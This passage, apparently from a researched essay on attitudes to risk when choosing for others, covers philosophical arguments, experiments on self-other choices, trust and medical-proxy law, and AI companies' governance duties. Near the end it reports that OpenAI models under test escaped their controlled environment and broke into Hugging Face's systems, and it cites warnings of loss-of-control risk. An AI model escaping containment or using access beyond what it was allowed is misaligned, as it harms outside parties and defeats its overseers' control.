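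Grouping outcomes by whether each person exists doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we multiply a gamble's value to Csaba if he exists by his chance of existing. This ranks H above G, but it fails in other cases. If Csaba has a one-in-three chance of a life worth 10 and otherwise won't exist, the gamble counts for about 3.33. Now add another one-in-three chance of a life worth 1. If he exists, he now has an even chance of 10 or 1, which is worth 3.25 to him, and two-thirds of that is only about 2.17. So an extra chance of a good life again makes the gamble worse. Mogensen knows of no repair that gives acceptable results, though he doesn't prove that none exists.

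### Counting non-existence as zero

Some philosophers hold that a person who never exists has a welfare level of zero. On this view, every gamble has a value for every possible person, and H scores slightly higher than G, at about 3.67 to 3.56. Mogensen accepts that this view would answer his argument but finds the view incredible. He thinks people who don't exist have no level of welfare, just as they have no height or weight.

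The proposal also has strange results when it isn't certain who will be born. Suppose a couple is sure to have one child with a life worth 50, but a million possible children are equally likely to be that child. Each of them has a one-in-a-million chance of 50 and otherwise gets 0. With $r(p) = p^2$, the values of their prospects add up to 0.00005. If the child were instead certain to have a miserable life worth −50, they would add up to about −100. The proposal gives a happy child almost no value and doubles the negative value of a miserable one, although in both cases the parents know exactly how good their child's life will be. It would also strengthen the case for extinction, because any particular future person is very unlikely to exist.

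### People who will exist anyway

Mogensen is more sympathetic to applying the ideal of respect only to people who are certain to exist. Our effects on everyone else would then belong to an impersonal part of morality, which isn't about what we owe to particular people. Possible people's welfare could still matter, but their attitudes to risk would not. A person-affecting view is more restrictive, because it counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever is chosen.

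Contractualists may need an impersonal part of morality even when there is no risk. Suppose a policy leads to a future population whose lives are worth living but much worse than those of the different people who would otherwise have existed. Nobody in this population can say that we owed it to her to reject the policy, because she would then never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. If the policy is still wrong, the reason can't be that we owed it to anyone in this population to reject it.

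Mogensen acknowledges that restricting the principle makes people's attitudes nearly irrelevant to the long-run future. But a slightly looser restriction would cover some important cases. Parfit describes a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills or injures thousands of people. Nobody alive at the time of his choice can be certain who these people will be, but we can plausibly assume that the same people will be born whether or not he checks the tank. We could therefore apply the cautious default to people whose existence doesn't depend on the choice. The problem with Csaba wouldn't arise, because the technician can't add anyone to the population. Most climate policies would still fall outside the principle because they affect who is born.

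Kumar objects to treating our duties to future people as impersonal. Mogensen reports Kumar's worry that obligations to particular people normally take priority over other reasons, yet the interests of people alive today shouldn't have absolute priority over those of future people. Mogensen answers that we may be wrong about how these two kinds of reason compare. The reply is fair, but it leaves open how cautious we should be when we act on impersonal reasons.

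### Caution on other grounds

Our choices can affect future people's attitudes to risk, which gives Kowalczyk and Venkatesh a different reason to doubt that we should defer to those attitudes. In one of their cases, a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her stable thirties. The first would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up bold. Caution favours the certain satisfactory life and boldness favours the gamble, so whichever child she has, that child's attitude implies that she should have had the other.

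She could avoid this by judging each option by the attitude of the child it would produce, but that can require choosing a worse option. Suppose a child raised in a quiet suburb would be cautious and have an even chance of 11 or −9, while a different child raised in the city would be bold and have an even chance of 10 or −10. With $r(p) = p^2$ for the first and $r(p) = \sqrt{p}$ for the second, the suburb scores −4 and the city about 4.1, so the parents would have to choose the city although it is worse for a child however things turn out. Buchak's default avoids this as long as the parents don't know how each place shapes attitudes, because it then assigns both children the same cautious attitude.

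Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest that a duty to avoid significant risks of harm to people who haven't consented would better explain our intuitions about caution. On this account, Pettigrew's lead climber should turn back because a fall would badly injure people who haven't agreed to the danger. The duty would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial procedure on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the doctor doesn't know the patient's attitude to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh don't claim that we have this duty.

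If we do, it gives the technician a good reason to check the tank, and she doesn't have to guess anyone's attitude to risk. It is harder to apply to a policy that also determines who exists, because a person whose life is worth living isn't worse off than she would have been without the policy. It also doesn't clearly avoid Pettigrew's conclusion. If creating a miserable life counts as harm but failing to create a happy one doesn't, painless extinction would prevent a lot of harm. To resist that conclusion, we also have to count the good lives that extinction would prevent.

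A utilitarian could also be cautious about total welfare without claiming to defer to anyone. Pettigrew has a second, weaker argument for this case, in which each person makes moral choices with her own attitude to risk. Mogensen's objections to the appeal to respect don't apply to this argument, so to avoid its conclusion, a sufficiently cautious utilitarian still has to reject Pettigrew's figures, his account of which futures are good, or her own caution about total welfare.

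## How people choose for others in experiments

Several of the arguments above rest partly on claims about how people behave. Bovens describes how morally good people feel after they gamble with someone else's health and lose, and Buchak appeals to an ordinary practice of playing safe with strangers. For about fifty years, psychologists and economists have tested how people choose for others. Their results matter here because an appeal to common practice fails if there is no such practice, and people can't carry out a duty to defer to others if they don't know what those others want. The results can't show which attitude to risk a chooser should use, since most people could be choosing badly.

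### Are people more cautious for others?

In a typical experiment, participants choose between a safe and a risky option for themselves, and either the same people or another group make that choice for someone else. To compare results across studies, researchers divide the difference between the average choices for self and for others by the standard deviation, which gives an effect size called *d* or *g*.

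Pavel Atanasov combined 28 effects from 18 studies, with 4,784 participants in total, comparing choices people made for themselves and for others. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), people were slightly more cautious for others (*d* = 0.15). If choices follow a bell curve, a random choice made for someone else is more cautious than a random choice made for oneself about 54% of the time. Where losses were possible, *d* was 0.33, which raises that figure to about 59%. Where people could only gain, there was no significant difference.

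Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, analysed 78 effects from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between the risks people took for others and for themselves (*g* = 0.009). But the results went in opposite directions for different kinds of decision. In this table, a positive figure means people took more risk for others.

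| Kind of decision | Effects | Difference (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 9 | 0.55 |
| Money | 54 | 0.01 |
| Medicine | 15 | −0.27 |

People are bolder when deciding whether a friend should pursue a new relationship and more cautious when choosing a patient's treatment. An overall average therefore mostly reflects which decisions researchers studied. These differences between decisions may be why individual experiments disagree so much. Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020) describes some studies that found a strong shift towards risk, some that found a shift towards caution, and some that found neither.

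Both meta-analyses found that people chose more cautiously for others than for themselves when the choices involved losses. This supports Buchak's default less than it seems to, because people choosing for themselves often gamble to avoid a sure loss. Someone who gambles less often for others may still be risk-neutral or even risk-seeking when choosing for them, while Buchak's default requires much more caution than risk neutrality.

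The medical result is the most relevant to the unconscious patient and her brother, but the medical decisions were hypothetical. About half of the effects also came from choices about recovering from an illness, which Batteux and colleagues classify as losses. Once they controlled for this and other features of the studies, the difference between medicine and money was only marginally significant. The money experiments often used real payments, but these were usually less than ten dollars or pounds.

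Newer studies suggest that differences between people's choices for themselves and for others are not robust. *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that people were more cautious about gains when choosing for others if they learned the odds from experience alone, but not if they were also given a description of the odds. *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, a preregistered study of professionals, found almost no evidence that their risk preferences or cognitive processing differed when they chose for others.

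### Conscience, blame or custom?

Even when people are more cautious for others, their reasons may not be moral. Atanasov suggests that choosers care more about avoiding blame for losses than about getting credit for gains. Batteux and colleagues cite evidence that doctors choose more conservatively for patients than for themselves because they fear legal consequences, which is a different motive from the sense of responsibility that Bovens describes.

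Fear of blame can also lead people to take risks for others. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* predicts that choosers who fear blame will seek sure gains for others but avoid sure losses, because a sure loss would clearly be their responsibility. On this account, the brother might gamble rather than choose the treatment with which his sister is certain to lose two years. Because fear of blame can be used to predict either caution or daring about losses, the explanation needs more detail before it explains much.

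Social Values Theory, proposed by the psychologists Eric Stone and Liz Allgaier, better fits the contrast between medicine and relationships. It holds that people choosing for others do whatever their society values in that kind of situation. If people admire boldness in love and prudence in medicine, they will choose accordingly. But as Batteux and colleagues point out, researchers find it hard to identify these values in advance. And if choosers do follow these values, their behaviour gives little support to a single default attitude to risk for all decisions.

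Xu's *Decision making on behalf of others* describes two experiments that bear more directly on Bovens's argument. In one, some participants could pay to take charge of a risky decision for recipients of social assistance. Those willing to pay took less risk for recipients than for themselves, while those unwilling to pay took more. This fits the idea that caution comes from concern for the other person.

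In the other experiment, a large representative sample of Norwegians chose whether a stranger would receive a fixed payment or one that depended on the roll of a die. Some participants expected to learn the outcome at the end of the study, some a week or three months later, and some never. If people are cautious because they dread finding out that they have harmed someone, those who would never find out should have taken more risk, but on average they didn't. Small payments may not cause much dread, so the finding is weak evidence about how a surgeon would choose. But it does suggest that ordinary people's caution when choosing for others doesn't depend on expecting to learn the outcome.

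### Whose attitude do choosers follow?

A chooser who wants to defer to a stranger has to guess the stranger's attitude to risk. In the three experiments of *A fundamental prediction error*, Hsee and Weber found that people expect others to take more risk than they would themselves, even when paid for accurate predictions. The bias disappeared when the other person was vivid rather than abstract. Choosers who simply acted on such predictions would generally take more risk for strangers than for themselves, but Batteux and colleagues found no such general difference. In Xu's Norwegian experiment, the risks people took for others were more closely related to their own attitudes to risk than to their beliefs about other people's.

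People don't treat strangers exactly as they treat themselves. *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making*, an experiment in which the choices affected real recipients, found that cautious participants took more risk for strangers than for themselves, and bold participants took less. Some of this could be a statistical artefact, because people whose first answers are extreme tend to give less extreme answers the next time. But the shift did not appear in choices for friends, where an artefact should also have appeared.

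At least three of the answers about whose attitude should count would produce this pattern. A chooser might think she should be risk-neutral with other people's money. She might prefer to use an average of people's attitudes. Or she might want to defer to the stranger and, knowing nothing about him, guess that he is like most people. *Deciding for others as a neutral party recruits risk-neutral perspective-taking* suggests another reason for neutrality. A chooser who knows little about others' preferences may find average value the easiest standard to justify. Buchak thinks caution is easier to justify. The choices alone can't show which reason people have or whether it is a good one.

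Ballyk (2025), in *Preference Aggregation in Social Choice Under Risk*, tested deference more directly. University students in Toronto chose between a coin flip for $10 and a sure payment, which rose from nothing to $10 in steps of 25 cents. In one task, they chose for themselves alone. In the main task, which came before or after it, their choice also determined what a passive recipient would get. For each sure payment in the main task, they could choose the coin flip, the sure payment, or whichever of the two the recipient had preferred when choosing for herself.

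Ballyk analysed the answers of 96 students in the standard version. About 43% let the recipient's preference decide at least once, and 37% did so at least twice. Those who deferred at all typically did so over a range of about $2.50. Ballyk also checked whether they were only trying to randomise or to avoid making a decision, and found no sign of either.

Most people who deferred set limits based on their own attitudes. The range of attitudes they accepted included their own in 90% of cases. None of the cautious choosers accepted only bold attitudes, and 73% of the bold ones accepted only bold or neutral attitudes. They behaved as if a recipient's attitude counted when it was close enough to one they could imagine choosing. This behavior is closer to a mixture of the permissive and deferential views than to either alone.

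These students had money at stake too, so they may have refused to defer out of self-interest. That explanation doesn't apply to the brother, who bears none of the medical risk himself. Ballyk also used what recipients chose for themselves as the standard, without asking what they wanted someone else to choose for them. The two can differ, as when Thoma's timid employee hires a tougher negotiator. An experiment that asked recipients both questions would show how often people want a representative who defers to their own attitude to risk.

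### Piercing the veil of ignorance

Kariv and Zame (2008), in *Piercing the Veil of Ignorance*, ask whether we can work out from the choices someone makes in ordinary life what she would choose behind the veil. They compare three settings. In the first, she chooses among gambles that affect only her own income. In the second, she decides how to divide income between herself and others, with no uncertainty. In the third, she chooses a distribution of income without knowing what her place in it will be.

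They prove that, under certain assumptions, her preferences in the first two settings determine her preferences in the third. For each possible outcome once the veil lifts, we find the income she would consider just as good if everyone else got nothing. We then treat these amounts as the prizes in an ordinary gamble and apply her attitude to risk.

Suppose a cautious person with the risk function $r(p) = p^2$ must choose between a society where one person gets 10 and the other nothing, and one where both get 4. She is equally likely to be either person. If she is selfish, the unequal society is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 to her, so she prefers the equal one, which is worth 4. Now suppose she values the other person's income half as much as her own. The unequal society is then worth 10 to her if she is rich and 5 if she is poor, so the gamble is worth 5 + 0.25 × 5 = 6.25. The equal society is worth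 only 4 + 2 = 6. Concern for the other person can therefore make a cautious chooser accept more inequality, because she still values the other person's income if she ends up poor.

The theorem requires that she not be so spiteful that she finds some distribution worse than everyone getting nothing, or so altruistic that no income for herself alone could match some distribution. It also requires that replacing each possible outcome of a gamble with one she likes at least as much never makes the gamble worse in her view. She can meet this condition without following expected utility theory, but it excludes some concerns about fairness. For instance, someone violates it if she is indifferent about which of two strangers gets a prize but would rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them.

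Harsanyi and Rawls expected choices behind the veil to meet stricter rational standards than ordinary tastes do. Kariv and Zame doubt that these choices have any special authority if they only combine a person's taste for risk with her taste for sharing. Buchak can reply that she doesn't let people bring their own tastes behind the veil. But then her moral conclusions depend on her reasons for choosing the cautious default.

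An experiment by Zame, Tungodden and colleagues (2026), reported in *Linking Social and Personal Preferences*, supports the theory as a description of behaviour. Participants made risky choices for themselves, divided money without risk, and made risky choices that also affected others. Their choices within each setting were mostly consistent but often contained errors. After allowing for these errors, the researchers found that a large majority fit the theory's predictions across the settings.

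### What people choose behind a real veil

*Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* (Hörisch, 2008) reports a laboratory experiment in Mannheim that simulated a veil of ignorance. One position started with 12 units of money and the other with none. Students chose how many units to move from the first to the second, and half of the amount moved was lost, so moving 8 units left 4 in each position. Some students knew they had the first position, while others chose before a random draw assigned them one of the two. Every student also made the choice with the same draw but nobody in the other position.

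| Situation | Average units moved |
|---|---|
| Student knows she has the first position | 1.61 |
| Behind the veil, with another person | 3.48 |
| Same risk, with no other person | 3.07 |

So most of the increase behind the veil seems to come from people insuring themselves. The rest came almost entirely from women, who moved 5.00 units behind the veil and 3.69 when alone, while men moved about the same amount in both cases. This difference needs more evidence, because only 40 women chose behind the veil. Only 14% of all the students behind the veil chose complete equality, which maximin requires.

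The version with no other person allows a rough check on how unusual Buchak's cautious default is. Each unit moved raises the worse outcome by 0.5 and shrinks the gap between the two outcomes by 1.5. Someone who values every unit of money equally should therefore move all 8 if she gives the better half of the possibilities a weight below one third. Someone who values an extra unit less the richer she is has even more reason to do so. Buchak guesses that the most cautious reasonable weight is one sixth, and even the milder $r(p) = p^2$ gives one quarter, so people with either weight should move all 8. Only 7 of 167 students did. This fits Buchak's expectation that most people are much less cautious than the default, though people may be more cautious when more than a few euros are at stake.

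In *Risk versus Social Preferences under the Veil of Ignorance*, Frignani and Ponti (2012) concluded that risk aversion alone can explain what people choose behind the veil. In *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance*, Heufer, Shachat and Xu (2022) showed how an average can be misleading here. They gave 92 students in Xiamen 40 pairs of problems. Both problems in a pair offered the same gamble over the student's own income, but in one of them another person would receive whichever amount she didn't.

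Heufer and colleagues compared each student's two sets of choices. When another person was involved, 33% favoured equality more and 28% favoured a higher total. These two groups roughly cancelled out, so the other person's presence made no difference on average. Only 17% chose as if nobody else were there, and the remaining 22% fit none of these descriptions.

A student's attitude to risk didn't predict which group she belonged to. Brennan, González and colleagues (2008), in *Attitudes toward private and collective risk in individual and strategic choice situations*, likewise found no relation between people's attitudes to risk and their concern for others. So we can't infer from how cautious someone is with her own money how much priority she would give to the worse off. Buchak can accept this, because she claims that the two *should* match when we choose for strangers. But the finding makes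 it harder to present her rule as a summary of what people already think.

### How well relatives know what patients want

Thoma's example assumes that the brother knows both how his sister values each outcome and how cautious she is. Relatives often misjudge even how the person values the outcomes. Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998), in *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, interviewed 414 patients at four American hospitals and the people who would decide for them. They asked each patient how much of a year in their current health they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health.

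On average, patients thought a year in their current health was as good as 9.7 months in excellent health. More than two thirds would give up at most one month of the year for excellent health, but 6% would accept two weeks or less of excellent health instead of the whole year. On average, the surrogates expected patients to give up only about 18 days more than they would, but a fifth of surrogates overestimated by three months or more.

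These questions concern the value of health and contain no gambles, so they don't measure attitudes to risk. Mistakes about value can still matter more than the choice of attitude. Suppose an operation would either restore a patient to excellent health or kill her, and she values her current health at 0.81 of excellent health, the average in the study. If she is risk-neutral, she should accept up to a 19% chance of death. If she is risk-averse, with $r(p) = p^{2.5}$, she should accept only about 8%. But a risk-neutral surrogate who underestimates the value of her current health by 0.25 would accept up to 44% on her behalf.

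The errors suggest that many relatives will think they know what a patient wants when they don't, which makes Buchak's Risk Principle hard to apply. Neither the surrogates nor statistical models based on patients' circumstances accurately predicted the patients' answers, so Tsevat and colleagues recommend asking patients directly. Someone who accepts the deferential view therefore has a strong reason to also ask patients about their attitude to risk while they can still answer.

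Even a good answer may become outdated, because patients' preferences can change. When Tsevat and colleagues asked the surviving patients again a year later, the patients were willing to give up slightly less time than before. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* describes a study of 50 older people in which someone could judge a state of health worse than death and then judge the same state better than death six months later. A relative who remembers exactly what a patient once said may therefore still choose something the patient would now refuse.

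## What the law requires of those who manage other people's interests

Relatives often misjudge what a patient wants, but someone still has to decide for her. Judges and legislators have therefore had to settle how much risk people may take on another's behalf. Their strictest rules apply to fiduciaries, who must by law manage someone else's affairs in that person's interest. The standard example is a trustee, who holds and invests property for beneficiaries.

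### From approved lists to whole portfolios

The American rule for trustees goes back to a Massachusetts case of 1830. John McLean had left $50,000 in trust, with the income to go to his widow for life and the capital then to Harvard College and the Massachusetts General Hospital. The trustees, who were also McLean's executors, funded the trust with manufacturing shares from his estate. The shares later fell, and the college and the hospital asked the trustees to cover the loss. English courts accepted little except government securities as safe for a trust, and the college and the hospital wanted the same rule in Massachusetts.

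Writing for the court in *Harvard College & Massachusetts General Hospital v. Amory*, Putnam rejected the claim against the trustees. He reasoned that no investment is entirely safe, since governments can lose their credit and titles to land can fail: "Do what you will, the capital is at hazard." A trustee need only act faithfully and with sound discretion, observing "how men of prudence, discretion and intelligence manage their own affairs" when they invest for the long term.

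Putnam also let the trustees consider McLean's own habits. McLean had recently put nearly half his property into manufacturing shares, which helped to justify their choice. But they couldn't have bought lottery tickets even if he had been a lucky gambler. The trustees could thus follow the donor's attitude to risk, within the limits of prudence. They also had to be fair to both sets of beneficiaries. It would have been wrong to choose shares in a company that paid large dividends but was due to close around the time the widow was likely to die, because nothing would have been left for the college and the hospital.

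Other states were warier. New York's highest court rejected company shares for most trusts in *King v. Talbot* (1869), and many legislatures drew up lists of approved investments, mainly government bonds and mortgages. Massachusetts kept its own rule, restated in *Brown v. French* (1878), and from the 1940s most other states adopted a similar one. But courts still tended to judge each investment separately, so a trustee could be liable for one bad purchase even if the fund as a whole had done well. At the start of the 1970s, according to Stimmel Law, a law firm, many trustees thought shares carried too much risk of liability and preferred long-term bonds. Consumer prices then roughly doubled in ten years, so the money repaid on those bonds could buy only about half as much.

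The American Law Institute responded with the prudent investor rule, published in 1992 in the Restatement Third of Trusts, an influential summary of the law. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994 turned the rule into a model statute, and nearly every state has enacted some version. Utah Code's *Standard of care* (2025) contains the central provisions. A trustee must use reasonable care, skill and caution, and courts must assess each investment as part of the whole portfolio. The trustee may choose any type of investment, but the portfolio must have "risk and return objectives reasonably suited to the trust".

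A trustee must also normally diversify. Suppose that shares all have the same average return, that each share's return has a standard deviation of 30%, and that any two returns have a correlation of 0.25. A fund divided equally among $n$ shares then has a standard deviation of

$$30\% \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big) \times 0.25}$$

With 25 shares this is about 16%, and adding more shares never brings it below 15%. Diversifying does not lower the average return, so a cautious beneficiary gains from it and a neutral one loses nothing. The remaining 15% comes from movements that affect the whole market. Investors usually earn a higher average return for bearing that risk, so the trustee has to decide how much of it suits the trust.

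### The same portfolio for two beneficiaries

The Act's official commentary contrasts a trust that supports an elderly widow of modest means with one that accumulates money for a young heir to a fortune. Suppose a trust holds $500,000. The trustee can put most of it in a diversified share fund, which earns 6% a year after inflation but may fall by 40% in the first year, or choose a safe portfolio, which earns 2%. The beneficiary might be a 25-year-old with a good salary who will receive the capital in 30 years, or a 75-year-old who needs $40,000 from the trust at the end of every year to live on.

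| Portfolio | Young beneficiary: value after 30 years | Retired beneficiary: full yearly payments |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, no early fall | $2.87 million | 23 |
| Shares, 40% fall in the first year | $1.63 million | 9 |
| Safe | $0.91 million | 14 |

The shares are proper for the young beneficiary, who ends up better off with them even after the fall. They are probably improper for the retired one. If they fall early, she would be left without support at about 85. If they don't, she may not live to enjoy the extra payments.

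The trustee can reach both answers without knowing how cautious either beneficiary is. The "risk tolerance" of a trust, as the Alaska Legislature's *Sponsor Statement for House Bill 321* uses the term, is therefore different from a risk attitude. A trust's risk tolerance depends largely on what the beneficiaries need, when they need it and what else they have. In Buchak's theory, most of these factors belong in the utility function.

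Attitude to risk matters more in closer cases, such as that of a retired beneficiary with a pension who would enjoy a larger income but could manage on a smaller one. The trustee may consider her wishes, but she can't require the trustee to speculate. The person who sets up the trust has more power, because the trust's terms can expand, restrict or remove the prudent investor rule, as the Texas Property Code's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* states. The law resembles the view that everyone should use a required standard when choosing for others, except that prudence allows a range of portfolios and the person who sets up the trust can change the standard.

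The law doesn't closely resemble Buchak's cautious default. Buchak thinks that people can't fault a chooser for too much caution, but a trustee who kept the young beneficiary's money in the safe portfolio for 30 years might well be in breach. In *Nestle v National Westminster Bank*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1992, a beneficiary argued that her inheritance of about £269,000 would have been worth over £1 million if the bank had invested it properly. She lost because she couldn't prove that the bank's failings had caused a loss, though the judges criticised the bank's management.

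### Directors, medical proxies and researchers

Company directors have much more freedom. Under the business judgment rule, American courts presume that directors made an informed decision in good faith, honestly believing that it served the company. A court won't hold them liable for a failed gamble unless a shareholder rebuts this presumption, for instance by showing a conflict of interest. A Delaware court applied the rule in 2009 when it dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored warnings about subprime mortgages.

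This is formally the permissive view, since directors can be as bold or as cautious as they like, but its usual justification favours risk neutrality. In *Gagliardi v. TriFoods* (1996), the Delaware judge William Allen explained that shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so they want each company to take risks that pay on average. Directors who had to compensate shareholders for failures, but received little of the profit from successes, would refuse many of those risks. Allen's reasoning resembles Zhao's argument about pooling. It works less well for employees, who usually have only one job, and not at all for outsiders who get none of the profit.

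Medical proxies come closest to having to defer to the person they represent. Under the Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act of 1993, a model statute for American states, a proxy must follow the patient's instructions and other known wishes. If these don't settle the matter, the proxy must act in the patient's best interest, taking the patient's values into account.

Courts have sometimes interpreted substituted judgment very broadly. In 1977 the Massachusetts court considered Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukaemia and a severe intellectual disability. Chemotherapy offered a 30–50% chance of remission, usually lasting 2 to 13 months, but with painful side effects that he wouldn't have understood. The court accepted that most patients choose treatment, but it approved withholding chemotherapy because it concluded that Saikewicz himself would have refused. The decision is consistent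 with Buchak's view that a majority's preference doesn't settle what to do for one person. However, Saikewicz had never been able to form a view about such a risk, so the court was probably judging his interests rather than what he would have chosen.

Following a patient's known wishes, and their best interests when those wishes are unknown, has the same structure as Buchak's Risk Principle, but "best interest" doesn't mean the most cautious choice. Some states come nearer to her cautious default by demanding strong evidence of a patient's wishes. In *Cruzan* (1990), the US Supreme Court allowed Missouri to require clear and convincing evidence of an unconscious woman's wishes before her family could withdraw life support. One reason was that doctors can later correct a mistaken decision to continue treatment, but not a mistaken decision to stop. However, continuing is the cautious option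 only if the patient wouldn't have regarded that life as worse than death.

Federal rules on research with children give the chooser much less discretion. An ethics committee can approve a study that involves no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of everyday life or a routine medical examination. If the risk is greater but the child may benefit directly, the expected benefit must justify the risk, and the study's balance of benefit and risk must be at least as favourable as that of the alternatives. If the child has no prospect of direct benefit, the risk may be only slightly above minimal, and the study must seek vital knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition. Other studies need special approval from the federal health department.

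Suppose a new drug has a 1% chance of causing serious harm. A committee could approve a trial in children with a deadly cancer, but it couldn't let researchers give the drug to healthy children for comparison. Parents must normally give permission, but even parents willing to accept more risk can't raise the limit on it. The committee can't raise it either, even if the study would help a million other children. The rules combine a cautious standard with the contractualist idea that benefits to many people shouldn't outweigh a serious burden on one person, although the special approval process leaves some room for exceptions.

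### Whose losses company directors must count

AI companies' decisions can affect people who never invested in them or agreed to deal with them. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. They may consider other people's interests when doing so also serves shareholders, and they must not knowingly break the law. An outsider can't sue them for failing to act as her fiduciary, so she has to rely on regulation and claims for damages.

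This can lead even very cautious directors to take large risks. Suppose a company worth $100 billion can legally launch a product with a 99% chance of adding $20 billion to its value and a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm to outsiders, which would bankrupt the company. Shareholders aren't liable for the company's debts, so they can lose at most their $100 billion. On average, they gain 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 100 = $18.8 billion, while outsiders lose $100 billion and recover at most $1 billion of it. A cautious director with $r(p) = p^{2.5}$ who counts only shareholders' gains and losses would still value the launch at about $17 billion.

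*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the corporate structures of the leading AI developers. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a form that Delaware created for companies that pursue both profit and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's lasting benefit, and it also has a separate trust.

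Delaware's statute requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit, but it doesn't rank them. The directors in the example could therefore refuse the launch for the sake of outsiders without having to show that shareholders would gain.

But under the statute, directors owe no duty to those outsiders. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A decision stands if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. In effect, the business judgment rule now covers a wider set of aims. Latsonas (2026) notes in *The Punctilio of Humanity* that Delaware's courts have yet to define what the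 balance requires. Lévesque thinks all these companies ultimately resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests.

### OpenAI's fiduciary duty to humanity

OpenAI went further than this in its 2018 Charter, written when it was a nonprofit, by declaring "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." It also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. Taken literally, the declaration makes everyone a beneficiary. Latsonas doubts that a duty this broad can constrain anyone, and a charity's beneficiaries generally can't go to court to enforce its purpose.

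In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC). The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the PBC's directors and, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, received 26% of its shares. California and Delaware agreed not to object, subject to conditions, and most of what remains of the duty now depends on those conditions.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirms that the Foundation's directors owe fiduciary duties to the Foundation, its mission and its public beneficiaries. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so these duties are the nearest legal equivalent of the Charter's sentence. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On other matters, they balance interests as the directors of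 any PBC do. The PBC must publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. But Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from advocacy groups, points out that the promise to stop and assist isn't in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, where it would bind the company.

If the product launch in the example counts as a safety issue, the conditions require the directors to compare its benefits to humanity with the $10 trillion of possible harm and to ignore the gain to shareholders. But the conditions don't specify how cautious the directors should be when they make that comparison. A risk-neutral director and a very cautious one could both sincerely consider only the mission and still disagree about whether to release a model. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, comes closer to stating an attitude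 to risk in *Our principles*, with a commitment to "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and to relaxing constraints as evidence improves. But he doesn't describe this as a fiduciary duty, and he reserves the right to change the principles.

Trust law is especially strict about divided loyalties, and OpenAI's arrangement differs most from a trust on this point. By October 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the PBC's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review by campaigners. These nine directors must therefore ignore shareholders' interests in some decisions and balance them in others. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance.

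The Foundation also has a financial reason to favour risk. It holds a warrant that will give it more shares if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Suppose one strategy is certain to multiply the price by eight, while another has an even chance of multiplying it by 15 or leaving it unchanged. Both multiply the price by eight on average, but only the gamble can earn the Foundation the extra shares. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the Foundation towards speed when the public needs caution.

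At the time of the restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion, all in one company. A trustee would normally have to sell some of these shares. The uniform act for charities also generally requires diversification, except in special circumstances or for assets that a charity holds mainly to advance its purpose. Bracy (2026) explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special class of stock lets the Foundation control the board even if it sells its 26%. It could therefore reduce its financial interest in a high share price without giving up control.

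The Foundation's safety and security committee can require the PBC to reduce risks, and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had formally asked for delays twice. That is some evidence against Lévesque's view that financial interests always win. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it defines "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell which decisions the mission-only rule covers.

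The danger can also begin before a model is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their controlled environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. In September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) described a meaningful near-term risk of irreversible loss of control and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. A trustee who thought a fund faced a comparable risk, and that too little was being done to reduce it, would have to change how the fund was managed.

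Enforcing the Foundation's duties falls to state officials. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the state's attorney general as representing the nonprofit's beneficiaries, "all of humanity". *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that the department has since served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. At a beneficiary's request, a court could remove a trustee who took improper risks, but almost none of these beneficiaries can vote in Delaware, and nobody has asked them how much risk they would accept.

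## How AI agents should take risks for the people they serve

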